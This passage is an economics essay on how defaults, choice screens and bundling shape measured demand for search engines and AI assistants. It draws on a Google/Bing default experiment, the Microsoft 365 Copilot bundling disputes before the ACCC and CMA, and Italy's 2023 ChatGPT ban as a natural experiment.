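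Inattention and effort are probably harder to separate than these estimates suggest. Some of the 42% who stayed with Bing without preferring it said that changing back was too much effort, which sounds more like a switching cost than inattention. Someone who forgets to undo a change she made for $10 may also differ from someone who has never looked at a factory setting. The 34% covers only the two months of the experiment, during which nobody reminded participants to change back.

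Bing's share during the two weeks was 31% among people offered $1 to switch, 64% among those offered $10 and 74% among those offered $25. Many people evidently care little which search engine they use, while about a quarter would not give up Google for two weeks for $25. The $1 offer may have had such a large effect partly because the participants take surveys for small sums, and such people may be unusually willing to change their habits for a dollar.

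In the fitted model, the typical Chrome user would need to be paid $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks if they hadn't tried it, and $2.99 if they had. The difference is only 21 cents (confidence interval 4 to 58 cents), but so many people are nearly indifferent that it raises the share of Chrome users who would freely choose Bing from about 3% to 18%.

It is less clear what people learned about Bing. For half of the $10 switch-bonus group, the extension reversed the order of the links on each page of Bing's results, so the best ones were usually at the bottom. These people raised their ratings of Bing by less than the others did. The reversal lowered ratings of Bing's links by about as much as using ordinary Bing raised them, so Google users had apparently expected Bing to be almost as bad as the reversed version. But the reversal reduced Bing's later market share by only 3.4 points, which could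 be chance, though the data are also consistent with a reduction of up to 9 points. People may have been choosing on other grounds, such as the layout, or may have become used to Bing.

### What other defaults would do

Allcott and colleagues then adjusted the sample to match the real mix of Chrome and Edge users and used the model to simulate the American desktop market under different rules.

| Scenario | Google's share | Change in consumer surplus per user per year |
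|---|---|---|
| Present defaults | 88.9% | – |
| No switching costs, inattention or misperceptions | 75.8% | +$5.92 |
| Active choice in every browser | 89.1% | +$5.47 |
| Correct beliefs about quality, present defaults | 79.7% | +$0.32 |
| Choice screen in Chrome only | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Bing as the default in every browser | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Bing as the default for two weeks, then a choice screen in Chrome | 74.1% | +$0.06 |

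A choice screen has users pick a search engine when they set up a browser or phone. If every browser had one, Google's share would hardly change, but users would gain almost as much as they would from removing every friction. Most of the gain would go to Edge users, some of whom prefer Google but have never changed the setting. Their switch to Google would be nearly offset by a few Chrome users switching away from it. A stable market share can therefore hide the fact that many people are using a product they would not choose.

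Making Bing the default everywhere would cut Google's share by 39 points, but it would leave users much worse off, because people who strongly prefer Google but don't pay attention would keep using Bing. The estimated loss depends on where the researchers cap the strongest preferences. They used $25 per two weeks, the highest payment they had offered, and a cap of $50 raises the loss to about $110. The delayed choice screen, which gives people two weeks with Bing and then asks them to choose, would lower Google's share by about 15 points without making users worse off on average. Allcott and colleagues concede that such a rule would be hard to carry out.

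Defaults could also matter through the data a search engine collects from its users. Hovenkamp (2024), in *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults*, shows in theory how this could magnify the effect of a small switching cost, σ. In his model, a default shifts demand by σ/[2(t − η)], where t measures how much users' tastes differ and η here stands for how much an engine improves as it gains users. If η is close to t, even a tiny σ moves many people. Evidence from Bing's logs suggests that the effect is modest in search. Allcott and colleagues estimate that giving Bing access to Google's data would raise the share of searches in which people click Bing's top result from 23.5% to 24.8%, but leave Google's market share unchanged to one decimal place. They describe this part of their analysis as more speculative than the rest.

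### How a choice screen understates push

The simulations can be used to calculate the push share for Chrome users. Google now has 98.7% of these users and would have 97.3% if they made an active choice, so the push share is (98.7 − 97.3) ÷ 98.7, or about 1.4%. If they also knew what Bing was like, Google would have 82.0%, and the push share would be 17%. An active choice is a good neutral setting only if people know the options. If a default has kept them from trying anything else, a later choice screen will count their preference for the familiar product as demand.

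But 17% is probably too high for the effect of Google's default alone. People might have avoided Bing because Google had the better reputation, even if every browser had always asked them to choose. Attributing the whole misperception to the default would require knowing how many Google users would otherwise have tried Bing, and no group in the experiment measures that. It also matters whether people learned about Bing or just got used to it. If two weeks were enough to form a habit, the switch-bonus group's final choices partly reflect a preference that the researchers created by paying people to switch, and many Google users' preference for Google may also be habit. Allcott and colleagues find that treating the change as habit leaves their simulated market shares essentially the same, but it would change what can be concluded from those shares about whether Bing was better all along.

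The frictions overlap, just as push channels can. Active choice in every browser raises Google's overall share by 0.2 points and correcting users' beliefs lowers it by 9.2, but doing both lowers it by 13.1. Someone who is inattentive and thinks badly of Bing will stay with Google if a regulator fixes only one of these problems.

The effect of inattention depends on how many people dislike the default, so a researcher cannot work out how much of a tool's use is push from the inattentive fraction alone. Most Chrome users want Google anyway, so inattention among 34% of them has little effect on its share. If Bing became Chrome's default, it would have 45.8% of Chrome users, although only 18% would choose it freely, so 61% of its use would be push. Suppose the same 34% applied to an AI assistant that comes switched on. If 10% of people would rather have it off, about 3% of all users would keep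 it on only through inattention. If 80% would rather have it off, that figure would be about 27%.

### Choice screens in practice

Regulators have tried choice screens on a much larger scale, with mixed results. Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025), in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, studied official interventions against Google's defaults. Google lost less than 1 percentage point of market share in the European Economic Area, but more than 10 points in both Russia and Turkey. They attribute the difference partly to how many users each intervention reached and to the local alternatives.

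The European figure is close to what one would predict from the active-choice group's results. The details of the screen seem to have mattered less than one might expect. At first, rival search engines had to bid in an auction for a place on Android's choice screen, but from September 2021 the most popular ones appeared for free. In their online appendix, Decarolis and colleagues find no significant effect of this change on Google's share, even though Google's largest competitor in each country now always appeared on the screen.

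Turkey's competition authority instead stopped Google from requiring phone makers to install its search engine as the default, and Huawei then made the Russian engine Yandex the default on its phones. People who bought those phones used Yandex unless they changed the setting, much as the default-change group used Bing. Google's larger loss in Turkey is therefore consistent with the experiment, although we can't tell from a country's market share how many Yandex users had come to like it and how many just hadn't got around to switching.

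Simulated choice screens have sometimes suggested much larger effects. Axios' *Google rival's study urges letting mobile users pick search defaults* (2020) describes tests on 12,000 people by DuckDuckGo, a competing search engine. The tests suggested that a menu would reduce Google's mobile market share by 20% in the United States, 22% in Britain and 16% in Australia. DuckDuckGo had an interest in the result, and test participants do not have to live with their choices. The real European screen may also have reached too few people to have such an effect. For browsers, a simulation in Mozilla's *Can browser choice screens be effective* (2023) suggested that a good choice screen makes people more satisfied, but that a bad design, such as one that lists the phone maker's own browser first, would weaken this effect. Mozilla also had an interest in the result because it makes the Firefox browser.

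Earlier experiments had pointed to misperceptions. For *The Anticompetitive Stickiness of Default Applications*, Vásquez Duque recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. As he explains in ProMarket, they searched for answers to trivia questions and earned a bonus for correct answers. Half chose which application to use, and the other half started with an assigned one. Most people who could choose picked Google, in proportions similar to its market share. Those who started with Bing or Yahoo tended to try the assigned application before switching to Google.

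People thought considerably better of Bing after using it, but not of Yahoo, even though both used the same search algorithm. Vásquez Duque suggests that a default may last only if users already regard it as a high-quality option. If he is right, suppliers can't count on exposure to create demand for whatever they install. However, his participants had a short task to finish, and he did not observe their ordinary searches. In a later draft, *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)*, Vasquez Duque (2025) still describes the evidence on whether choice screens work as limited.

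### Limits of the search experiment

Allcott and colleagues studied only desktop computers, which accounted for 55% of American web traffic in 2023, because they could not run parts of the experiment on phones. Switching may be harder on phones and in search bars built into the operating system. Participants were younger and more educated than American adults overall. They also had to say that they used only one browser on their computer, and probably few of them used a computer managed by an employer. Reweighting by age, income and education gave similar results, but it can't correct for characteristics the researchers did not measure, such as being unusually comfortable with settings menus.

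In *Competition by Design*, Kandula, Cohney and Mayer describe a study meant to fill some of these gaps, with fifteen groups across desktop computers and iPhones. On the iPhone, a small program changes the default automatically, whereas Allcott and colleagues had to ask people to change it by hand, which draws attention to the setting being studied. Some participants see a list of search engines with Google last, or without Google at all. Others receive information about DuckDuckGo, which could show whether reading about a rival works as well as using it. A second phase checks whether the changes last. The paper gives no results, so we don't yet know whether people are more likely to keep the default on phones.

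Three of the five researchers who ran the search experiment had worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft supplied the Bing data. A fourth, Matthew Gentzkow, had been a litigation consultant for Google and belonged to a research network that Microsoft funds. The results don't clearly favor either company, since most people did prefer Google but Bing was better than they thought. The public registration, *Default Effects in Web Search* (Allcott, 2024), shows that the team filed its analysis plan on February 27, 2024, about three weeks before recruitment began. Filing the plan early left less room to choose convenient comparisons afterwards, but it does not protect the simulations, which depend on the model's assumptions.

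### Running it on AI assistants

No published experiment appears to have changed people's default AI assistant at random and followed what they did. Bhargava, Kramer and Wipusinawan (2025) expect preset defaults to spread from search engines to chatbots, which would make such an experiment more important. The nearest studies from 2026 ask about hypothetical products and don't switch anyone to a different assistant. Lee and Yang (2026) registered an experiment, *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, in which people choose between hypothetical assistants from private companies and public bodies. For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users and had them choose between hypothetical plans with different prices and privacy terms.

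Zou's survey suggests that misperceptions could matter as much for assistants as for search. Among people who had heard of Claude but did not use it, 41% ranked it among the three assistants they trusted most, compared with 76% of its users. For ChatGPT, the difference was 24 points. Zou, who works for the company Profound, concludes that people come to trust these products through use. But people who already trust Claude are also more likely to try it, which would produce the same difference. A randomly assigned trial, like the switch bonus, could separate these two explanations.

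The search model needs several changes before it fits assistants. Its two options are Google and Bing, with no option to go without a search engine. With an assistant built into a phone or a word processor, the more important choice is often whether to have it at all. An experiment would therefore need groups that start with the assistant on, groups that start with it off, and an active choice between on and off. For someone who has had AI answers above her search results for a year, the unfamiliar option may be "off". The equivalent of the delayed choice screen would be to turn the assistant off for two weeks, then let people choose whether to bring it back.

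People are also more likely to use several assistants than several search engines. Before the search experiment, Google users in the sample made 98% of their searches on Google. In Zou's survey, four in five people had tried a second assistant, and 43% deliberately used different assistants for different tasks. Awan and colleagues, whose respondents mostly used several chatbots, infer that switching costs are low, but this may be premature because adding a second assistant is easier than giving up the first. A researcher would have to measure how people divide their tasks, since a new default might change which assistant someone uses for quick questions on her phone but not which one she uses for coding.

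Recording this would be hard. Most assistants have a phone app, and a browser extension misses what people do there. Search researchers have a similar problem. Princeton University's instructions for a study of iPhone searches require participants who have the Google app to delete it before continuing. Removing every other route to an assistant would make the data cleaner, but it would also take away choices that people have in ordinary life.

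The largest change concerns memory. Many assistants store what a user has told them and draw on it in later conversations. OpenAI advertises this with the line "The more you use it, the more useful it becomes" (quoted in Columbia Journalism Review, 2026). *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that people who leave an assistant lose this memory and have to teach a new one their preferences, so switching becomes harder over the years. The argument is theoretical, and there is little evidence yet about the size of the effect. In Zou's survey, people whose main assistant was Gemini reported the lowest switching costs, although Zou describes Gemini as a settled default for them. Inattention or contentment would explain why they stay with Gemini better than lock-in would.

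One way to add memory to the model is to change the condition for switching to

Δζ̃ + Δχ − σ(1 − δ) − m(h) > 0

where h is the history a person has built up with her present assistant and m(h) is what that history is worth to her in each period. The effort of changing a setting is a single cost, which the factor 1 − δ spreads over time. The loss of a useful history continues until the new assistant has built up one of its own, so it can hold back people who would find σ trivial. It is also an unusual kind of obstacle because it is partly a benefit. An accountant who keeps an assistant because it has stored how her clients like their reports is getting real value from it.

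Researchers could measure m with the tools that companies now offer to attract each other's users. Google lets people import memories and whole chat histories from other assistants into Gemini, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The New AI Chatbot Battleground*. Suppose researchers paid two random groups of ChatGPT users to move to Gemini, but let only one group use the import tool. If 30% of that group and 20% of the other stayed after the payments ended, the 10-point difference would be the effect of the transferred history. This estimate would probably be a minimum, because an import may not reproduce everything the old assistant did with the same information.

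The trial would also have to last longer than two weeks. Allcott and colleagues could assume that two weeks was enough to learn what Bing was like, but an assistant that improves with a user's history would still be close to its worst by then, while the user's old assistant would keep everything it had stored. A short trial could therefore make people look loyal to their first assistant when they had not yet seen what the second would be like after a year. In a long trial, the version of the model they had agreed to test might be replaced before the end.

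## Bundling: Copilot in Microsoft 365

The people in the search experiment could change their default for free. A bundle has one price for several products, so a buyer who wants only one of them also pays for the others. Microsoft sells its AI assistant, Copilot, this way to households that subscribe to Microsoft 365, the package that includes Word, Excel and Outlook. Most businesses have to buy a similar assistant separately, on top of their Microsoft 365 licences. Comparing the two groups gives some idea of how much a bundle can inflate the number of people who appear to want AI.

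### Why bundle sales hide demand for the parts

The economist George Stigler explained why bundling can pay in a 1963 note on a Supreme Court case about film distributors, which had made television stations take weak films along with good ones. William Adams and Janet Yellen developed the idea in *Commodity Bundling and the Burden of Monopoly* (1976). Their reasoning carries over easily to software. Suppose a seller has only two possible customers, an accountant and a student, and these are the most they would pay per year:

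| | Office suite | AI assistant | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | $150 | $5 | $155 |
| Student | $100 | $60 | $160 |

If the seller prices the products separately, it maximizes revenue by charging $100 for the suite, which both customers will pay, and $60 for the assistant, which only the student will pay. It takes in $260. If it sells the products only as a pair, it can charge each customer $155 and take in $310. The bundle brings in more because the customers value each product differently but the pair almost equally. Bundling also doubles the number of customers paying for the assistant, although the added customer values it at only $5.

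Nobody could tell this from the seller's accounts. Two sales at $155 show only that each customer values the pair at $155 or more. The accountant used to buy the suite alone for $100 and kept paying when the price rose to $155, but knowing this doesn't help much. The assistant may be worth $55 to her. Or, as in the table, the suite may always have been worth far more to her than she paid, and the seller has used the new product to charge her more for the old one.

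The example so far ignores the cost of running the assistant. If that cost is $20 a year per customer, the accountant gets something worth $5 that costs $20 to supply. Adams and Yellen treated this as a waste that bundling can cause, and showed that a seller may earn more from "mixed bundling", which means offering the pair while also selling products separately.

| What the seller offers | Customers with the assistant | Revenue | Profit after the assistant's costs |
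|---|---|---|---|
| Suite at $100 and assistant at $60 | 1 | $260 | $240 |
| Only the pair, at $155 | 2 | $310 | $270 |
| Suite at $150, or the pair at $160 | 1 | $310 | $290 |

With the last offer, the accountant buys the suite alone, and the student pays an extra $10 to get the assistant too. Their choices also give some evidence of demand for the assistant.

The result depends on what the suite costs by itself. If the seller still offers the suite separately at the old price of $100 and sells the pair for $155, the accountant saves $55 by buying only the suite, and the seller's profit falls to $235. The seller then earns more if the accountant never hears of the cheaper plan. The ACCC, Australia's competition and consumer regulator, alleges that Microsoft hid such a plan for this kind of reason.

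### What bundling does for buyers

Bundling can also be good for buyers. Almost every product is a bundle of things that somebody could sell separately, and few people would want to shop for a spelling checker to go with their word processor. One sale, one bill and one installation cost less than two of each.

The case for bundling is stronger for digital products. In *Bundling Information Goods* (1999), Yannis Bakos and Erik Brynjolfsson showed that when extra copies cost almost nothing, a large bundle can reach people whom separate prices would exclude, because differences in how much people value each part average out. If the assistant cost nothing to run, separate pricing would waste the $5 of value the accountant could get from it. But assistants cost money to run. Microsoft has started charging business customers by the credit for some AI use, which suggests that the cost is too large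 to ignore.

A bundle also lets people discover a product that they can judge only by using it and would never have installed themselves. Similarly, the payments in the search experiment led some Google users to try Bing and keep using it.

An assistant inside a spreadsheet can work directly on the figures, while a user has to paste them into a chatbot in a browser. This seems to me the best reason to build the assistant into the applications, but it doesn't justify charging for them together, since Microsoft's business assistant works inside the same applications and has its own price.

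### When a tie shuts out rivals

Stigler's note was part of a wider argument, made mostly by economists at the University of Chicago, that a monopolist gains nothing by using one product to take over the market for another. Buyers will pay only so much for a package, so a seller that charges more for the second product than it is worth to them has to cut the price of the first by the difference.

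Michael Whinston showed in *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* (1990) that this argument assumes a second market with many competitors and no large fixed costs. Suppose an office suite is worth $100 to every customer and costs nothing to supply, and an assistant costs $20 per customer to supply. A firm that sells them separately earns $100 per customer on the suite whichever assistant people choose, and it has no reason to sell its own assistant for less than $20.

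If the firm sells only the pair, it also loses the $100 a customer would have paid for the suite when she chooses a rival's assistant. It would therefore rather accept any price above $20 for the pair than lose her. At $90, she gets the assistant free and $10 off the suite, which a rival with the same costs cannot match. A rival that sells too little to cover its fixed costs will leave the market, and the firm can then raise its price.

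The strategy works only if the rival believes the firm will keep the products bundled, because such low prices also hurt the firm for as long as the rival stays. Building the products into one makes that easier to believe. Whinston also found that if the second product is useless without the first, the monopolist usually has no reason to drive rivals out, because a better assistant from any company would make its suite more valuable. This reasoning applies less to chatbots, which people also use without an office suite.

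AI assistants have large fixed costs, but the biggest rivals do not depend on Office users to cover them. Some earn money from Copilot, which uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*). Small companies that sell assistants for documents or email are probably at more risk.

Most businesses that bought a rival's assistant would also keep Office, so the rival could charge only for what its product does better than Copilot, which they already have. If that difference is worth $8 a month to a firm, the rival can't charge it more than $8, even if the assistant would be worth $25 to a firm that had none. Ingham (2026) reports in *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has a similar worry that customers may not buy an alternative when Microsoft's package already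 has the feature.

Excluding rivals would also distort later measurements of demand. If a tie drove better assistants off the market, users might happily keep the one that remained, and a measure based on an active choice between "on" and "off" would count all of their adoption as pull.

### Two ways of selling Copilot

Microsoft added Copilot to its Personal and Family plans in Australia on October 31, 2024, and in the rest of the world in January 2025. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*, subscribers in Britain got the assistant at no extra charge until their renewal date. Microsoft then moved subscribers who had not opted out to a more expensive plan that included it. An annual Personal plan costs £84.99 with Copilot, compared with £59.99 for the "Classic" plan without it. Subscription Insider's *UK CMA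 Investigates Microsoft 365 Copilot Price Changes* reports that Microsoft had 84 million consumer subscribers at the time of the change and said most of them would get Copilot.

Businesses have been able to buy Microsoft 365 Copilot since November 2023, at a list price of $30 per month for each user licence, or "seat". Microsoft first published the number of paid seats in January 2026, and that number had doubled by July. *Azure Tops $100 Billion As Microsoft Reports FY26 Q4 Results* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros) estimates the number of Microsoft 365 seats as of July, and *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) gives the total for October.

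| Results published in 2026 | Paid Copilot seats | Paid Microsoft 365 business seats | Share with Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 15 million | 450 million | 3.3% |
| April | 20 million | over 450 million | about 4% |
| July | 30 million | about 464 million | 6.5% |
| October | not disclosed | 470 million | – |

In October, Microsoft gave growth rates for Copilot instead of a new seat count. Daily users had risen nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year, and the number of customers with over 50,000 seats had risen more than eightfold (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). These figures suggest that use is growing quickly, but they do not show how many people use Copilot.

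Bundling put Copilot into most of 84 million household subscriptions at their next update. Employers, who had to decide whether to pay for it, had bought it for only about one business seat in fifteen after more than two and a half years. It seems very unlikely that nearly all households would have added Copilot if they had faced a similar decision.

The comparison is a poor experiment, though, because the extra price is so different. A British household pays £25 more a year, while a business pays $360 a year per seat at the list price. Foley (2026) says in *Microsoft* that many customers now receive discounts of 20 to 40%, which lower the price to between $216 and $288. Many more businesses would surely buy Copilot for £25 a year.

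The buyers and products also differ. A purchasing department decides for thousands of people, so it may refuse a tool that some of them want or buy seats for employees who never asked for one. The business version now includes agents, which carry out longer tasks by themselves, while the consumer plans come with an allowance of AI credits.

Free versions make the business figures particularly hard to interpret. Microsoft includes a simpler assistant, Copilot Chat, in business subscriptions at no extra charge, and says this version has "multiples more" users than the paid product. An employer that declines to pay $30 may therefore want AI but find the free tool good enough. Copilot Chat is also part of a bundle, so sales to businesses are not a clear example of AI sold separately either.

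In January, Greg DeMichillie, an analyst at the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft, concluded that Office was not much of an advantage in getting people to pay for AI. He pointed out that OpenAI had about 35 million paying users, more than twice as many as Copilot, without an office suite to attract them. He allowed that Microsoft might just have integrated Copilot with Office badly. But OpenAI's paying users were mostly consumers choosing for themselves, and they were only a small minority of ChatGPT's users, just as the seats with Copilot were a small minority of business seats. The two products may have similar trouble turning users into buyers.

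### Why paid seats doubled

User demand probably explains some of the doubling in six months. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in July that the product had changed dramatically in the last quarter alone and that people with Copilot used it as intensively as Outlook or Teams. If so, people who have it are finding uses for it, although employers presumably gave the first seats to those likely to use it most.

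Other causes would produce the same growth. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros points out that the increase from 20 to 30 million came in the last quarter of Microsoft's financial year, when large deals tend to close because customers can get discounts on the products the company wants to promote. It also notes that Copilot remained below 7% after three years of heavy promotion.

Bundling may have contributed too. In the same quarter, Microsoft began selling E7, a $99-a-month package that combines Copilot with security software, a system for managing AI agents, and the contents of its older E5 package. By July, hundreds of large customers had bought "millions of seats", and by October there were thousands of customers. If Microsoft counts E7 seats as paid Copilot seats, some of the ten million new ones came from a bundle. A firm might have chosen E7 mainly for the security software, in which case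 its purchase would reveal little about its demand for Copilot.

Charging by use avoids some of these problems, since an employer that pays per task has a reason to stop when the tasks aren't worth the money. Nadella told investors that this spending is tied directly to the value AI agents deliver. The number of Copilot customers paying this way grew by more than 75% between July and September 2026.

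Microsoft scheduled usage-based billing to be on by default from December 1, 2026 for Copilot Business, the version for firms with up to 300 seats. The default limit is 4,000 credits per user per month, and the reseller that manages a firm's account can set it to zero. Figures after that date will be harder to interpret, because any rise in spending will combine spending by firms that wanted to spend more with spending by firms where nobody changed the setting.

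### The hidden plan in Australia

The ACCC sued Microsoft in the Federal Court in October 2025. It alleges that the company misled roughly 2.7 million Australians who had a Personal or Family plan with automatic renewal. The annual price had risen from A$109 to A$159 for the Personal plan and from A$139 to A$179 for the Family plan.

Microsoft had told these subscribers about the change in a blog post and two emails. According to the ACCC, the messages gave people the impression that they could either pay more for a plan with Copilot or cancel. A third option, the Classic plan, kept the old features at the old price. To find it, subscribers had to go to their account settings, select "Cancel subscription" and continue to the next page.

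The ACCC alleges that Microsoft left Classic out on purpose, to get more people onto the expensive plans. This motive is plausible, because a cheaper plan shown only to people who try to cancel can keep some of them without lowering the price for everyone else. That would also explain why Microsoft offered Classic at all. Whether it was the motive is for the court to decide.

In November 2025, Microsoft apologised to Australian subscribers, conceded it could have been clearer about the plans without AI, and offered refunds to people who switched to Classic. The ACCC is asking for penalties, compensation for subscribers and orders against similar conduct. No judgment appears to be public yet, so the ACCC's account of Microsoft's conduct remains an allegation.

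When Microsoft announced the worldwide change in January 2025, it did say that existing customers with recurring billing could switch to a plan without Copilot, as Subscription Insider notes. Subscribers who follow technology news may therefore have known about Classic when those who read only their own emails did not, so the people who switched are a poor sample of those who would have liked to.

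### Two cases in Britain

The CMA opened a similar consumer case on July 27, 2026, into whether Microsoft gave Personal and Family subscribers clear information about their options and the difference in cost before they renewed. The CMA's *Microsoft* (2026) schedules evidence gathering until December and an update by the end of the year. The CMA has made no finding. Microsoft said it was reviewing the regulator's concerns and would cooperate, according to PYMNTS, a trade publication.

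New British rules on subscription contracts will not start until spring 2027, so the CMA is relying on older consumer law, as the law firm TLT explains in *CMA launch consumer protection investigation into Microsoft 365 subscriptions*.

In May 2026 the CMA began a separate competition case concerning businesses and public bodies. On October 16 it proposed to give Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software, which means a company has "substantial and entrenched market power". The status would let the CMA set requirements for how Microsoft sells its products, but it imposes no rules by itself and does not imply wrongdoing.

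The investigation covers Copilot's features in Office applications, according to the law firm Macfarlanes in *Getting down to business*. The CMA plans to examine whether customers can freely choose the best AI tools and whether other suppliers can compete with Copilot on equal terms.

Microsoft disagrees with the proposal. A spokesperson told reporters that all its products, including Copilot, are "open and interoperable" and that customers can use them alongside competing services. According to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026), Microsoft argued in its formal response that customers choose its products for their value, that the proposed scope is too broad, and that commercial success is not evidence of entrenched power.

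Google, which sells competing office software and AI, supported the designation. The Coalition for Fair Software Licensing, which campaigns against Microsoft's licensing terms, wants the CMA to make Microsoft separate parts of its packages. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) gives February 13, 2027 as the deadline for a final decision.

Microsoft's point about interoperability is relevant to whether rivals can reach customers, but it does not show whether customers want Copilot. A business may be free to add another assistant and still have Copilot only because it came with E7. A large market share does not establish supplier push either, as the search experiment showed with Google.

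The CMA has commissioned interviews with British customers about why they buy Microsoft's software and what else they could use, according to its *Microsoft's business software ecosystem* (2026). The interviews may help explain particular decisions, but buyers may not know what they would have done if the same package had been on sale with and without Copilot. If Microsoft were required to sell both versions, researchers could observe which one buyers chose.

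### What the Classic plan could reveal

Microsoft's consumer plans nearly provided such an observation. Subscribers had Copilot for a while at no extra charge, so they could learn what it was like before their renewal date, when two plans were on sale. Their situation resembled that of the group in the search experiment that tried Bing and then made an active choice, except that Microsoft did not show every subscriber both plans.

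Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 of every 100 subscribers who renewed ended up on the Copilot plan and 5 on Classic. Suppose also that if all 100 had seen both plans side by side and had to pick one, 60 would have chosen Copilot and 40 Classic. The push share among subscribers to the Copilot plan would then be (95 − 60) ÷ 95, or about 37%. We can therefore calculate push directly from the share of informed customers who choose Classic and the share of subscribers who were on the Copilot plan under the original arrangement.

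The choice between the two plans measures push at a particular price. Someone who values Copilot at A$30 a year would choose Classic to save A$50, but would use Copilot if both plans cost the same. To learn how many people would rather not have the assistant at all, Microsoft would have to offer some subscribers both plans at the same price. The A$50 difference shows how many would pay that much for Copilot, which is more useful for judging whether the bundle's revenue reflects demand for AI.

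Classic also had disadvantages unrelated to AI. Microsoft offered it only to existing customers, and only for a limited time, as the law firm Bristows notes in *Microsoft Copilot and subscription transparency*. Some people may have avoided it because they expected to lose it soon. A fair test would keep both plans available for the same length of time.

The number of subscribers who switched to Classic would not be enough to measure demand for it. Dividing that number by all subscribers would understate demand, because many never saw the plan. Dividing it by those who reached the cancellation page would probably overstate demand, because they were already unhappy enough to start cancelling. The true share most likely lies between these two figures, which could be very far apart.

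Australians who received the refund offer were better informed, but they still had to read a message and act on it. Some who would have preferred Classic could stay on the Copilot plan through inattention, so low take-up of the refund would be weak evidence that people wanted Copilot. High take-up would be strong evidence that they did not want it at that price.

No figure for any of these groups appears to be public. The ACCC says only that it believes many customers would have chosen Classic if they had known about it. Microsoft presumably has the numbers, since it bills each subscriber for a particular plan. The court may need an estimate to work out compensation, because subscribers who would have chosen Copilot anyway lost less than those who would have kept their old plan.

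## Rollouts, bans and court orders as natural experiments

Microsoft could find out how many subscribers want Copilot by showing some of them both plans side by side. Outside researchers can't make it do that, but they can look for an event that changes access to a tool for some people and not for comparable others. Such events have included actions by regulators and phone companies, and a botched maintenance job.

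### Difference in differences

Suppose a messaging app adds an AI assistant in one country in March but not in a neighboring country. Researchers ask adults in both countries whether they used any AI assistant in the past week.

| | December | February | April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the update | 16% | 20% | 32% |
| Country without it | 16% | 18% | 23% |

Between February and April, use rose by 12 points in the country with the update. Some of that would have happened anyway, because AI was spreading everywhere, and the 5-point rise next door shows roughly how much. The estimated effect is

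(32 − 20) − (23 − 18) = 7 points

Economists call this method difference in differences. It implies that 25% of adults in the first country would have used an assistant in April without the update. The update therefore accounts for 7 of the 32 percentage points, so the push share for this one channel is 22%.

The calculation assumes that use would have grown by the same amount in both countries without the update. Nobody can check this directly, but earlier data can cast doubt on it. Between December and February, use had already grown by 4 points in the first country and 2 in the second. If the first country would have kept gaining 2 points on its neighbor every two months, the effect of the update is only 5 points. Researchers also run placebo tests, in which they pretend the event happened on an earlier date and check whether the method finds no effect.

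Spillovers can bias the estimate too. If people in the second country hear about the assistant from friends across the border and start using AI, the subtraction removes part of the real effect. Simultaneous changes are often harder to deal with. A better AI model that comes out everywhere in March adds little bias, because it raises use in both countries. But if a phone company gives away AI subscriptions only in the first country, the 7 points will include the effect of its offer. Using several comparison countries helps, as does checking whether the estimate changes when one is left out.

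The result also depends on which products the survey covers. If it had covered only the new assistant, use would have jumped from zero even if every user had switched from ChatGPT. In that case, the update would have pushed people toward one supplier without creating any new AI users.

### Events that add push and events that reveal pull

When a supplier preinstalls an app or gives away subscriptions, the extra use that follows measures supplier push. If a ban or outage then removes the tool, or the free offer ends, anything people do to keep using it is evidence of user demand. Installing special software to get around a ban takes much more effort than changing a setting, and a default can't explain why someone would do it.

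People who don't get around a ban may still value the tool, since their employer may forbid the workaround or they may not know how to do it. When a supplier ends an offer, such as a free year of an assistant, the drop in use may well be smaller than the rise at the start, because people who found they liked the assistant may keep it. The rise shows how much use the supplier brought about, and the drop shows how much of that use still depends on the supplier's help.

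### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, then lifted the ban about four weeks later. Everyone in Italy lost ordinary access at the same time, regardless of how much they liked or used ChatGPT. This makes the ban more useful to researchers than gradual adoption, in which the keenest people usually adopt first.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied the ban's effect on programmers who use GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They followed more than 36,000 people in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the ban and four after it. Without some extra controls, their model is

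Yᵢₜ = βDᵢₜ + αᵢ + λₜ + εᵢₜ

Y is 1 if person i produced anything on day t, and 0 otherwise. D is 1 only for Italians after the ban. The term α absorbs lasting differences between people, λ absorbs anything that affected everyone on a particular day, and ε is the remaining noise. β is then the difference in differences.

On an average day, about 23% of these people produced something. The estimated effect of the ban was 0.6 percentage points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Less experienced users, who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, did slightly better without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that novices may lose time on faulty answers they don't recognize, or that ChatGPT may distract them. They found no sign of different trends in the days before the ban and no similar pattern in placebo tests on two earlier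 periods.

Italians also looked for ways around the ban. On the first working day, searches for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points compared with an estimate based on other EU countries. These points are on Google Trends' scale, which sets the busiest day to 100 and doesn't show how many people searched. Over the week, the number of people using Tor bridges, another way to hide one's location, rose by about 9%.

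This is good evidence of pull. ChatGPT was four months old, did not come with a phone or an office suite, and now took some trouble to reach. But the figures do not show how many people actually reached it. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily data on VPN use, and some people who searched for a VPN may never have installed one. Many companies also prohibit VPNs on their networks, so some workers who wanted ChatGPT may have had to wait.

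The productivity results depend heavily on the study design. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reported that productivity recovered quickly after the ban, which implies that it had first fallen. The later version found no overall fall.

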